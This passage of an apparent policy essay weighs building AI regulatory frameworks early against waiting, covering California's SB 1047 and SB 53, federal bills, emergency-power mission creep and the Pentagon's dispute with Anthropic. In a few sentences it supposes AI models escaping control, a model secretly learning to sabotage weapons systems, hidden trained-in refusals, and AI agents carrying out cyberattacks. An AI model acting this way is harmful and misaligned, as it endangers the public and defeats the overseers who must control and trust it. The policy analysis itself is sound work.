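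| Build a framework, wait, then decide | $1.2 billion − *k* | $1.0 billion − *k* |

If delay does no harm, the framework wastes *k*. If the legislature is slow, the framework is the best of the three policies as long as *k* is below $0.4 billion. Rinehart therefore uses the same theory as Winter and Bullock but disagrees with them about two facts, how much harm happens while a legislature deliberates and how much a framework costs. Rinehart also writes that regulators can hold their authority in reserve, but this applies only to an agency that already has authority over the problem. Where no statute covers a danger, the government has no such authority and would have to start by introducing a bill.

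The International Center for Law & Economics, in *ICLE Comments to OSTP on AI Regulatory Reform*, also defends waiting and cites private spaceflight as a precedent. In 2004 Congress put commercial human spaceflight under the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but barred the agency from writing rules to protect the people on board until a later date, unless a serious incident occurred first. Companies had to tell passengers about the risks in writing and get their consent. The center says this law helped create an industry that now has reusable rockets, private space stations and lunar landers. The law probably deserves less credit than that, since most reusable rockets carry satellites, and the ban on passenger-safety rules did not affect those launches.

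The spaceflight law was an extensible framework, with a named regulator and a rulemaking power that stayed dormant until triggered. It delayed only the safety rules for people who had agreed to fly. From the first day, the FAA could license launches and enforce safety standards to protect the general public. Most people a dangerous AI model could hurt are like the people on the ground, because they haven't agreed to the risk. The law is therefore a better precedent for licensing frontier models than for leaving their developers unregulated.

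A decision to wait can also be as hard to reverse as a rule. Congress first set the ban on passenger-safety rules to expire in 2012 but has extended it several times, once about a year after a pilot died in a test flight in October 2014. The ban now runs until 2028.

### Existing law as the alternative

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, is the best-known advocate of permissionless innovation. This is the view that people should be free to build new things without asking permission, while the government enforces existing laws and encourages voluntary standards. Winter and Bullock reply that nobody would apply this to private ownership of nuclear weapons, and that AI may become about as important militarily. They accept that governments overregulated nuclear power and that the resulting air pollution has probably killed hundreds of thousands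 of people.

The nuclear comparison supports only the claim that some oversight is inevitable. Thierer's side can accept this and say that the oversight already exists. Rinehart counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other governance documents relevant to AI, in addition to consumer protection law and the power to recall products. The disagreement is therefore about whether these are good enough.

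In *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, Dickinson and Frazier (2025) make the strongest case for relying mainly on the common law, which judges develop case by case. Judges already ask whether a product was defective or a company careless, and they can ask the same about AI. Lawsuits also bring out facts about what went wrong. Statutes are harder to change, because companies reorganize around them and then have reasons to keep them. For example, a California rule on furniture flammability effectively became a national standard, and manufacturers across the country treated furniture with flame retardants that may be toxic.

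California has begun to test this approach. In November 2026 its attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by the company's agents, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). Existing law can evidently at least get an AI developer into court. But the suit came about four months after the public learned of the attack on Hugging Face, and other developers may not learn from it for years how well they have to contain their models. Lawsuits are also a weak deterrent against the largest harms, because a company that could pay for a hack could pay for only a fraction of the damage from a pandemic.

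Dickinson and Frazier accept that legislatures may need to act on truly new risks, but want any such statute to be narrow and temporary. It would have a sunset clause, a required review of its results, and a "sunrise clause" that delays its duties until the agency can enforce them. A sunrise clause protects companies from pointless paperwork, but it also lets opponents stop a duty from ever starting by refusing to fund the agency. Dickinson and Frazier prefer the courts because they don't expect many legislatures to write statutes like this when voters reward visible action more than patient revision. Someone who trusts legislators more could use the same three devices to write a good framework.

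### How long capacity takes, and whether private regulators could supply it

California offers some evidence that building capacity is slow. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a system for certifying independent verification organizations. He then issued an executive order directing the responsible agency to hurry, with a deadline of 1 May 2027 to publish the application requirements and criteria. Verifiers can't apply until these are published, so even on an accelerated schedule the state will take about eight months to open applications.

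Britain, by contrast, set up a taskforce on advanced AI in 2023 with £100 million, made it a permanent institute that November, and was publishing test results on leading models by the following May. Winter and Bullock note that the British institute gets roughly ten times the funding of its American counterpart. The estimate of "years" may therefore hold only for governments that won't pay to move faster. Money doesn't remove every obstacle, though. A reader of Bullock's article pointed out that the US Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling on removal protections makes it harder to build an expert staff that lasts across administrations.

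Private regulators might already have the expertise. *Regulatory Markets*, by Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes that governments license private firms as regulators and set the results these firms must achieve, such as a maximum accident rate. AI companies would have to hire one of them, and the firms would compete to find the cheapest way of achieving the result. Dean Ball's version is voluntary, and developers that joined would get protection from some lawsuits. Either system would be easier to update than ordinary regulations, because a private regulator could change its tests in a week, without notice and comment.

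Winter and Bullock like much of this, but they point out that both proposals need a competent government office to license the private regulators and revoke bad licenses. A private body also can't force a company to comply once the company decides to leave. Private governance would still need public capacity, but for judging regulators instead of models.

The private firms also have to stay independent of their customers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories. The state's November 2026 recommendations suggest that officials might assign evaluators to companies rather than let companies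 choose their own. Hadfield was one of four experts who advised on those recommendations, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The plan combines private regulation with substantial public regulation, including state standards and shutdown orders.

### What it costs innovation

The premise that an early framework is nearly free is strongest for reporting. According to Winter and Bullock, a rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed during the Biden administration would have required about five companies to each send the bureau one email every few months. The companies asked for changes to the details and for secure handling of their information, but they didn't object to the basic idea. Winter and Bullock admit that audits cost more, and that badly designed whistleblower rules could help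 employees take trade secrets.

Dickinson and Frazier warn that audits and disclosures accomplish little if the government can't judge what it receives. They compare them to the environmental impact statements that US agencies must prepare before major projects. A typical statement may cost between $250,000 and $2 million, and the Government Accountability Office found little information on whether the benefits justify the cost. This is a reason to fund experts before requiring paperwork, which is close to what Winter and Bullock recommend.

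Rinehart raises the problem that giving a regulator options creates uncertainty for companies, especially under empty frameworks. Suppose a law lets an agency require licenses for frontier models but doesn't say who would need one. A startup deciding whether to spend $500 million on a training run, and its investors, would have to account for a licensing system that may never exist. The law could reduce investment before the agency had written any rules. Agency-made definitions, which Winter and Bullock do recommend, create a milder version of this problem, since a company below the threshold this year can't be sure of staying below it.

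Companies face uncertainty without a framework too. In June 2026 Anthropic took two models offline after a letter that it could not have anticipated from any published rule. Bullock argues that if AI progress leads the public to suddenly demand regulation, companies may prefer a government that can respond in a competent and targeted way. A framework could therefore reduce uncertainty if it had clear outer limits, but one without limits would add to it.

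### The demand for binding standards

Other critics think radical optionality is too cautious. On 16 September 2026 ARI (2026) and 19 other organizations, including Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to the Senate about its AI bill. They argued that transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards, that the government should set these standards itself, and that independent evaluation should be compulsory. They also thought the summer's incidents had made the danger clear. If they are right about that, there is less of the uncertainty described in the second premise, and so less reason to hold back.

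Winter and Bullock answered this kind of critic in advance. They wrote that their measures have a better chance of becoming law, and that people who want more can support them while campaigning for the rest. But a first step can also reduce the pressure for a second, as may have happened with the weak chemicals law of 1976, which Congress didn't overhaul until 2016. Winter and Bullock also accept that preparation might stop being enough if transformative AI were imminent and serious dangers were appearing, but they give no test for recognizing when that point has arrived. Another reader of Bullock's article called this the harder problem, since an option is useful only if its holder eventually decides when to exercise it.

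The 20 organizations and Winter and Bullock disagree mainly about when Congress should grant the power to set standards. The organizations asked senators for a law that empowers the government to set standards, with the details left to later rulemaking, rather than a statute that specifies testing methods. They also complained that neither the public nor lawmakers have any meaningful insight into what the unreleased models can do, and officials need that information before they can write good standards. Winter and Bullock would collect the information first and wait to see whether standards are necessary. The organizations want Congress to grant both powers at once so that it doesn't have to pass a second law.

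### SB 1047's veto and return

The argument also depends on the premise that legislatures can't pass a good law in time once the danger becomes obvious. Winter and Bullock support this by noting that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. Events since then in California and Congress are a better test of the premise.

California's legislature acted early. It passed SB 1047 in August 2024, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored how people used them. He asked a group of experts for advice, and their 2025 report (Bommasani et al.) led to the narrower SB 53, which took effect 459 days after the veto. After the incidents of summer 2026, Newsom issued an order on 18 September, eleven days short of two years after the veto. In it he asked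 for recommendations on a "kill switch" for frontier models and other changes, reviving parts of the bill he had rejected (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

| | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, in effect 2026 | Recommendations of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut models down | No duty | Developers must show that they can; the state may order it in an emergency |
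| Outside checks | Yearly audits from 2026 | No duty | Independent testing during training, development and release |
| Reporting of serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 48 hours |
| AI that designs AI | No limit | No limit | The state may cap it |

The recommendations are not yet law. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown authority.

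If Newsom had signed SB 1047, its shutdown and reporting duties would have been in force for about 18 months by the time the public learned of the Hugging Face attack. It isn't clear that those duties would have prevented the attack. The bill mainly addressed mass casualties and damage of at least $500 million, and the leading developers could already switch off models on their own servers. Yearly audits might have uncovered weak containment earlier. The veto probably reduced the state's access to information more than it reduced safety, although the two are connected.

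Congress did worse, and in early December, about four and a half months after the attack became public, there was still no federal statute. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill as early as the following week. Six days later, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the window before the midterm elections as essentially shut. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and Senator Ted Cruz said that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, Everett and Gold, 2026).

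This owes more to political opposition than to slow procedure. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would make the country lose its lead over China, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). President Trump called the issue a "hoax." But in a Quinnipiac poll, 91% of Americans wanted the country to establish safety guardrails for AI (Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026)).

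So the premise holds, but the reason is disagreement among the people who had to approve a law, including Newsom in 2024, rather than the pacing problem. A framework helps by reducing the number of people who have to agree, from two chambers and a president or governor to one official. This makes a response faster but also makes misuse easier. If that official thinks the danger is a hoax, the power stays unused and the framework saves no time.

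### A worked calculation

The trade-off can be written as a rough inequality. Building a framework now is worthwhile if

*p* × *h* × *d* > *C* + *q* × *M*.

On the left, *p* is the chance of a danger that the framework could stop, *h* is the harm per day until the government responds, and *d* is the number of days the framework saves. On the right, *C* is the cost of building and running the framework, *q* is the chance that officials seriously misuse it, and *M* is the damage if they do.

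All the numbers in this example are hypothetical. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a danger that does $50 million of harm a day, and a framework would save 480 days. The left side is 0.1 × $50 million × 480 = $2.4 billion. If the framework costs $0.2 billion and there is a 5% chance of a misuse that does $10 billion of damage, the right side is $0.2 billion + $0.5 billion = $0.7 billion, so the framework is easily worth building. If the misuse would do $50 billion of damage, the right side is $0.2 billion + $2.5 billion = $2.7 billion, so the framework is not worth building.

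The next table shows how far each input could move, with the others unchanged, before the answer flipped.

| Input | Value used | Answer flips at | How much anyone knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the danger, *p* | 10% | Below 2.9% | Unknown; there is no record of similar cases to count |
| Harm per day, *h* | $50 million | Below $14.6 million | Unknown; it could be trivial or thousands of times larger |
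| Days saved, *d* | 480 | Below 140 | Partly known from how long past laws took |
| Cost, *C* | $0.2 billion | Above $1.9 billion | Best known; budget offices can estimate it |
| Chance of misuse, *q* | 5% | Above 22% | Unknown |
| Damage from misuse, *M* | $10 billion | Above $44 billion | Unknown, and partly not a matter of money |

The 480 days are close to the 459 that California took to go from the veto to SB 53. The cost equals two years of the $100 million a year that a June draft of the FRONTIER Act would have provided. No comparable figures exist for the other four inputs. Small errors also add up. If the danger is half as likely as assumed and the misuse twice as likely, both sides equal $1.2 billion.

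The formula also assumes that the framework would stop the harm completely once officials act, and that they would act at the right time. It treats every day of harm as equally bad, although a pandemic gets worse as it spreads. It also counts all misuse as new. The government already has powers that it can misuse against AI companies, so *q* × *M* should include only the misuse that the framework adds. That could be less than zero if the framework replaced an existing power with a more tightly limited one.

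### Different answers for the three grades

A registry and a power to halt training would save different amounts of time, so they need separate calculations. Suppose, again hypothetically, that a legislature takes 480 days to pass a law and an agency then takes 360 days to write the rules. A government that has only built capacity still needs both stages, but better information might save it 120 days. An unfilled duty saves the legislature's 480 days but still needs the rules. A dormant power skips both stages and saves 840 days. The results below assume the same danger and the same $0.2 billion cost for each.

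| Grade | Days saved | Expected benefit | Expected misuse it can bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity only | 120 | $0.6 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Unfilled duty | 480 | $2.4 billion | $2.2 billion |
| Dormant power | 840 | $4.2 billion | $4.0 billion |

The last column is the benefit minus the cost, which is the most that *q* × *M* can reach before the framework stops being worthwhile. Capacity has the smallest margin but also gives officials the least to misuse. A 4% chance of leaking trade secrets worth $10 billion would use up its margin. The dormant power looks best on benefits, but an 8% chance of a $50 billion misuse would cancel them. Reasonable people differ a great deal on whether 8% is too high or too low an estimate for a power to shut down the most valuable products in the economy, and the arithmetic doesn't settle the question.

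The 840 days saved also depend on officials noticing the danger when it appears. Without staff who can test models and read incident reports, a Secretary with a shutdown power might not know when to use it, and the days saved could fall to almost nothing. The best reason to build this capacity first is that the larger powers depend on it, while it is useful even without them. That reason doesn't depend on any of the invented numbers.

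Winter and Bullock propose reporting, audits, testing, better hiring, protection against theft and definitions that an agency can update, all of which fall well short of a dormant power. They deliberately leave out any large expansion of emergency powers, although writers on AI risk focused on such powers for years. The executive would need to act quickly if a model escaped control or helped terrorists make a weapon, but it could also use these powers to punish political enemies. Winter and Bullock take the federal government's recent conflict with Anthropic over a defense contract as a warning. They would rather require governments to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. Anyone who cites radical optionality in support of section 8 of the FRONTIER Act or the AI Kill Switch Act is using it to support something Winter and Bullock chose not to recommend.

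Their omission does leave a gap. In an emergency, officials would still act, using whatever old powers they could find, as the Commerce Department did with its export letter in June. Section 8 would close off some of those powers and, in exchange, create a new one with deadlines, hearings and eventual judicial review. Someone could share all of Winter and Bullock's worries about emergency powers and still prefer section 8 to the export letter.

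## Mission creep and abuse of standing powers

Winter and Bullock left emergency powers out of their strategy because they feared how officials would use them. A standing power can go wrong in several ways. Mission creep occurs when a power drifts from the purpose the legislature intended. It can happen openly, with court approval, and the new purpose may be a good one. Abuse means using a power against opponents or without the facts the law requires. Capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates.

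Mission creep, misstated facts and lenient regulation need different remedies. A narrower statement of purpose can stop mission creep, but it does little about an official who misstates the facts. Judges can examine the facts, but they rarely hear cases about a regulator who is too lenient with an industry, because nobody in the industry sues.

### From a wartime embargo to tariffs on most of the world

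Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917, six months after the United States entered the First World War. One section let the president control foreign exchange, gold exports and international transfers of credit. In March 1933, in peacetime, President Franklin Roosevelt cited that section to close every bank in the country. Three days later, Congress approved the closure and extended the section to any national emergency a president declared.

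The law set no time limit on the emergencies presidents declared. President Harry Truman declared one in December 1950 because of the Korean War, and in 1968 President Lyndon Johnson relied on it to limit how much American companies could invest abroad. In 1971 President Richard Nixon declared another and put a 10% surcharge on imports. When importers sued, government lawyers defended the surcharge under the 1917 Trading with the Enemy Act, and an appeals court agreed.

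In 1973 a Senate committee found four national emergencies still in force, the oldest from 1933, and about 470 legal provisions that gave the president extra powers during an emergency. Congress responded with two laws. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a president must name the powers an emergency activates, and the emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 confined the Trading with the Enemy Act to wartime and gave presidents narrower economic powers in peacetime, for use against an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes at least substantially from abroad. But IEEPA's drafters kept the older act's wording about regulating imports, which an appeals court had read in 1975 to allow Nixon's 1971 import surcharge.

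Presidents have used IEEPA mainly for sanctions, beginning with Iran in November 1979. They have renewed that emergency every year since, and about 50 declared emergencies were in force at the end of 2025. After Congress let the American export control statute lapse in August 2001, President George W. Bush declared an emergency and used IEEPA to keep the same regulations in force. The regulations rested mainly on that emergency for 17 years. This mission creep suited almost everyone, including Congress, which did not pass a new statute until 2018.

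In February 2025, President Trump used IEEPA to impose tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China, citing drugs and migration, and in April he extended them to most of the world, citing trade deficits. No president had used the act for tariffs in its first 47 years. By the time the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources* that the power to "regulate" imports doesn't include tariffs, some had been in force for about a year and importers had paid well over $100 billion. Government lawyers had defended the tariffs partly by citing the 1975 Nixon ruling, in which a court accepted a much smaller stretch of the law.

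### The Defense Production Act and AI

The Defense Production Act of 1950, another law from the Korean War, lets the president require companies to accept defense orders and fill them first. It also lets the government demand information about industries that matter to defense. Congress has widened the act's definition of national defense several times, for example to include preparing for disasters. Presidents used the act for ventilators in 2020 and infant formula in 2022. This is also mission creep, though Congress wrote most of it into the law.

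The Biden administration relied on the Defense Production Act's power to demand information when it required developers of the largest AI models to report on matters such as safety tests and the protection of model weights. According to Winter and Bullock, some conservatives objected to this use of the act. The objection has some force, because a law for mobilizing industry in wartime is an odd basis for routine supervision of commercial software. But Congress had passed no law on AI reporting, so the administration used the nearest one available. A reporting statute would have served the same purpose without the legal doubt.

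In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might use the act to make the company supply its Claude models without restrictions on their use. The previous administration had used the act to learn how safe AI models were, but this use would have removed a developer's safety limits. Hegseth never carried out the threat, so no court has ruled on whether the act allows this. Federal regulations let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer won't accept the supplier's regular terms of sale, which would have given Anthropic an argument against such an order.

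Supporters of an AI framework are right that old powers get stretched when no purpose-built law exists. A new AI statute would have made it unnecessary to stretch the Defense Production Act in 2023, but Hegseth could still have made his 2026 threat unless the statute also narrowed that act.

### The Department of War and Anthropic

American intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Later that year the department asked the company to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If the company refused, the department would either label it a supply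 chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts of what followed, which are largely undisputed. Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain label and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The department wrote its formal justification, a four-page memo, the following Monday.

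The department designated Anthropic under two laws. A 2010 statute lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems if an adversary might sabotage those systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 allows similar exclusions. Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts, and the courts reached conflicting results.

| | 2010 law | 2018 law |
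|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| First ruling | Blocked, 26 March | Left in force, 8 April |
| Main ruling | Struck down, 27 August | Upheld by two votes to one, 25 September |
| Next step | Government says it will appeal | Anthropic asked for a rehearing, 13 October |

The government's first argument is that the military must control its own operations, and it can't plan around a tool if the supplier decides which lawful missions the tool may serve. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic's leaders had told him officials would need to call the company in real time to get an exception to its limits. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Nobody can fully inspect a large AI model, so a supplier that disapproved of a mission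 could in principle train a hidden refusal into the next version.

The appeals court in Washington found this persuasive. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The court ruled that the department had "ample support" for finding a risk that the 2018 law covers (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026)). Thayer (2026), in the America First Policy Institute statement *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticize the department and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses.

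Anthropic argues that the department punished it for disagreeing in public. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told officials that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He had also offered to help the military move to another supplier. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against protected speech, denied the company a hearing and misapplied the 2010 law. The government had dropped its early claim that Anthropic could switch Claude off during an operation, because the company has no access to a model once the military has installed it. Officials also conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models. The remaining reason was that they no longer trusted Anthropic, which the memo attributed largely to the company's statements in the press.

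Some of the timing is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Hegseth had also threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security. The government says it would have judged the risk the same way if Anthropic had refused in private.

The two rulings conflict less than they seem to because they apply different statutes. The 2018 law's definition covers manipulation by "any person," while the 2010 law requires "an adversary." Judges remain divided on whether distrust of a supplier justifies more than choosing another one. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, called the department's actions "spectacular overreach" at the hearing (Whitford (2026)). But the government conceded that Hegseth had no statutory authority for his ban on all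 commercial dealings with Anthropic. That ban was clearly an abuse, and it stood for 27 days until Lin blocked it. In that time, more than a hundred business customers contacted the company with worries about the designation and the bans.

The dispute is over how far the military may go in shutting out a supplier, since Lin's orders never required it to buy Claude. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. In April the Washington court called this a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and weighed it against interfering with military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The company's request for a rehearing was still pending in November. Morse (2026) predicts in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive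 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court will probably grant the request, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panels that sided with the executive.

Winter and Bullock, writing in April before either main ruling, thought the government appeared to be abusing powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime. They also thought that in a real emergency a government might need to act quickly to cut a company out of military supply chains or force it to change a model. If a developer's model had secretly learned to sabotage weapons systems, hardly anyone would want the Secretary to wait for notice and comment. But a law that allows such quick action can't limit the power to officials who will use it well.

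Their general answer to overzealous regulators is oversight by Congress and the White House. In this case the President announced his own ban before Hegseth did, so White House oversight offered no protection. Their proposal that governments use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders would not fully address this case either, because Anthropic's objection was partly that some dangerous surveillance is legal. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* acknowledges the general problem that an AI built to follow the law can still exploit gaps in it.

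### Capture by the regulated companies

A captured regulator may keep competitors out or ask too little of existing companies. American airline regulation is the standard example of keeping competitors out. The Civil Aeronautics Board licensed airlines from 1938, and a new airline had to show that its service met the "public convenience and necessity." Existing airlines could therefore argue that a route already had enough flights. Between 1950 and 1974 the board received 79 applications from companies wanting to enter the scheduled domestic market and approved none. Congress began to phase out the board's control of routes and fares in 1978.

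In 2026 critics made the same accusation against the leading AI companies. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan for legislation "regulatory capture." The accusation is plausible because testing, outside evaluators and legal staff take up a much smaller share of a large company's revenue than of a challenger's. A company that already meets a standard voluntarily also has an interest in making it compulsory for rivals.

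Supporters can reply that the plan's heaviest burden would fall on the leading companies. Competitors could catch up while a leading company observes Amodei's waiting period between models, and most of the frontier bills exempt small developers. This reply is partly right, but a challenger loses the exemption at about the time it becomes a serious competitor. The support of groups such as ARI, which want stricter rules than the companies do, is better evidence that the case for regulation isn't only commercial.

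The airline example is a reason to look at the grounds on which a regulator may refuse a license. The FRONTIER Act's criteria concern catastrophic risk, not whether the market already has enough developers. The grounds for refusal matter more in a licensing bill like MONITOR, under which a refusal keeps a model off the market.

Hashim made the opposite complaint about Anthropic, criticizing its draft bill as too weak. Both complaints can be right, because a law can be expensive enough to discourage new companies and still fail to stop a dangerous release.

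### How the limits on a power held up

Drafters of AI laws mostly rely on a familiar set of safeguards, and the cases above tested nearly all of them.

IEEPA has a strict purpose clause. A president may use its powers only against the declared threat, and they "may not be exercised for any other purpose." The clause didn't stop the tariffs, because the President declared that trade deficits were a threat. The Supreme Court never decided whether they were. It struck down the tariffs because they weren't among the actions the act permits. Judges are more willing to decide what a verb means than to tell a president what counts as an emergency, which is another reason for an AI law to list exactly what an order may do.

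The supply chain laws show how much small choices of wording in a definition can matter. In California, Judge Lin held that the word "adversary" and the reference to sabotage pointed to covert attacks, not to an open argument about contract terms. Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that, under the broader 2018 wording, the Secretary has "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The AI Kill Switch Act's broad loss-of-control trigger is open to the same objection.

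The 2010 law requires the Secretary to find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Hegseth made that finding in one standard sentence, and nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered an alternative. Because the decision was announced first, the findings were also paperwork for a conclusion already reached. But the requirement gave Lin something concrete to check, and the missing analysis became one of her reasons for striking down the designation. A findings requirement seems to do little to restrain an official at the time, but it helps a judge afterward, provided that the judge can review the finding.

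Judges defer heavily to the executive on national security, so the formal standard of proof may matter less than who collects the evidence. The department's regulations called for the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael wrote the assessment while he was negotiating the disputed contract. He said his office had taken over such assessments for AI after a reorganization. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act has a similar weakness, because the Secretary of Commerce would control the hearing on the order. Requiring a technical assessment from an office with no stake in the dispute, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would address this problem more directly than raising the standard of proof. The center is also part of the Commerce Department, though, so its independence would need protection.

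Section 8 has an exclusivity clause that would make it the only federal route for limiting a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A similar clause in the 1978 Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act made that act and the ordinary wiretap laws the exclusive means of electronic surveillance inside the country. After the September 2001 attacks, the National Security Agency monitored some Americans' international communications without the court orders the act requires. The Justice Department argued that Congress's authorization of military force and the president's constitutional powers permitted this. The program ran for more than four years before the *New York Times* revealed it in December 2005, and it came under court supervision only in January 2007.

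An exclusivity clause is still better than none. In 1974, after the Nixon surcharge, Congress created a tariff power for balance-of-payments problems. It limits a tariff to 15% and 150 days unless Congress extends it. Congress didn't make this power exclusive, so in 2025 the administration could choose IEEPA, which has neither limit. President Trump turned to the 1974 law on the day the Supreme Court ruled against his IEEPA tariffs. Section 8's clause would not have helped Anthropic in February, however, because Hegseth's stated reason was the security of military systems, not catastrophic risk.

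### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause requires supporters of a power to act to keep it, instead of requiring opponents to act to end it. To end a declared emergency against the president's wishes, Congress must pass a resolution and then override a veto, so 34 of the 100 senators can keep the emergency going. A power with a sunset clause lapses unless the legislature passes a new law, which 41 senators can usually block under the Senate's filibuster rules.

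Emergencies declared under the National Emergencies Act expire after a year unless renewed, but the president alone can renew them. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act similarly lets the Secretary renew an order every 90 days. Real sunsets, where the legislature decides on renewal, have a mixed record.

| Law | Original limit | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, 1950 | Under two years | Congress has renewed it more than 50 times |
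| UK Prevention of Terrorism Act, 1974 | Six months | Parliament renewed or replaced it until it passed a permanent law in 2000 |
| USA PATRIOT Act, 16 surveillance provisions, 2001 | End of 2005 | Congress made 14 permanent in 2006; the other two lapsed in 2020 |
| Canada's preventive arrest and compelled testimony, 2001 | Five years | Lapsed in 2007; Parliament restored both in 2013 |
| US ban on assault weapons, 1994 | Ten years | Lapsed in 2004 |
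| US export control statute | Lapsed in 2001 | The president continued the controls under IEEPA until 2018 |

These are well-known cases, not a random sample, so they can't show how often sunsets end a power. Still, renewal seems to be the usual outcome when security agencies use a power and few voters notice it. The weapons ban, which restricted an industry with a strong lobby, expired on schedule. An AI law may both give agencies powers and impose duties on industry. If it sets a single sunset date for both, officials would defend the powers they find useful while the industry campaigned against the duties it dislikes. The powers could then survive and the duties lapse, which is the reverse of what cautious drafters intend.

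A sunset can prompt lawmakers to limit a power even if they don't end it. One of the two surviving PATRIOT Act provisions let investigators obtain records relevant to a terrorism investigation. The government secretly used it to collect records of nearly all Americans' phone calls, until Edward Snowden revealed this in 2013. The provision was due to expire on 1 June 2015, which gave Congress a reason to vote. Without a deadline, the program's supporters could have kept it by doing nothing. On 2 June, Congress passed a law that ended the bulk collection.

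The export control case shows the other weakness of sunset clauses. The statute expired, but the controls continued under an older power with fewer limits and less review by Congress. A legislature that puts a sunset on an AI law also needs to consider which older power officials would use once the law expires.

### Reports to the legislature

Reporting requirements depend on lawmakers reading the reports and acting on them. The 2010 supply chain law requires the Secretary to tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures the department considered. Hegseth sent six identical notices that didn't mention any. The government argued that the omission was harmless, partly because Congress hadn't asked for more, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected the argument.

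The National Emergencies Act requires Congress to consider every six months whether to end each emergency, but for decades Congress largely ignored this requirement. In 2019 it voted twice to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to pay for a border wall, and he vetoed both resolutions. In 2023 it ended the Covid emergency, with President Biden's signature, about a month before he planned to end it himself. In March 2025 the House avoided a vote on the emergencies behind Trump's first tariffs of that year by adopting a rule that the remaining days of its session wouldn't count toward the deadline for voting.

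LawAI proposes the reverse for the government's own use of AI. Congress would ban AI in certain sensitive government work, perhaps including criminal investigations and domestic intelligence, until it approved a particular system by ordinary legislation. The approval could include a sunset date and reporting duties, and Congress could make it void if any condition were broken. Officials who wanted the system would then have a reason to give Congress full information, and the ban would stay in place if Congress did nothing.

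The proposal would have changed the argument over surveillance between Anthropic and the department, because a system for analyzing Americans' data might have needed a vote before any supplier had to decide whether to allow it. It wouldn't have applied to the supply chain label, which concerned whom the government buys from. The proposal is also too slow for an emergency order against a dangerous model. For those orders, a legislature could let the official act at once but have the order expire after a few weeks unless lawmakers vote to continue it. A justified order might then lapse because a divided Congress couldn't agree, so drafters would have to weigh that risk against the risk of letting an official renew an order indefinitely.

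## Democratic legitimacy and the displacement of state law

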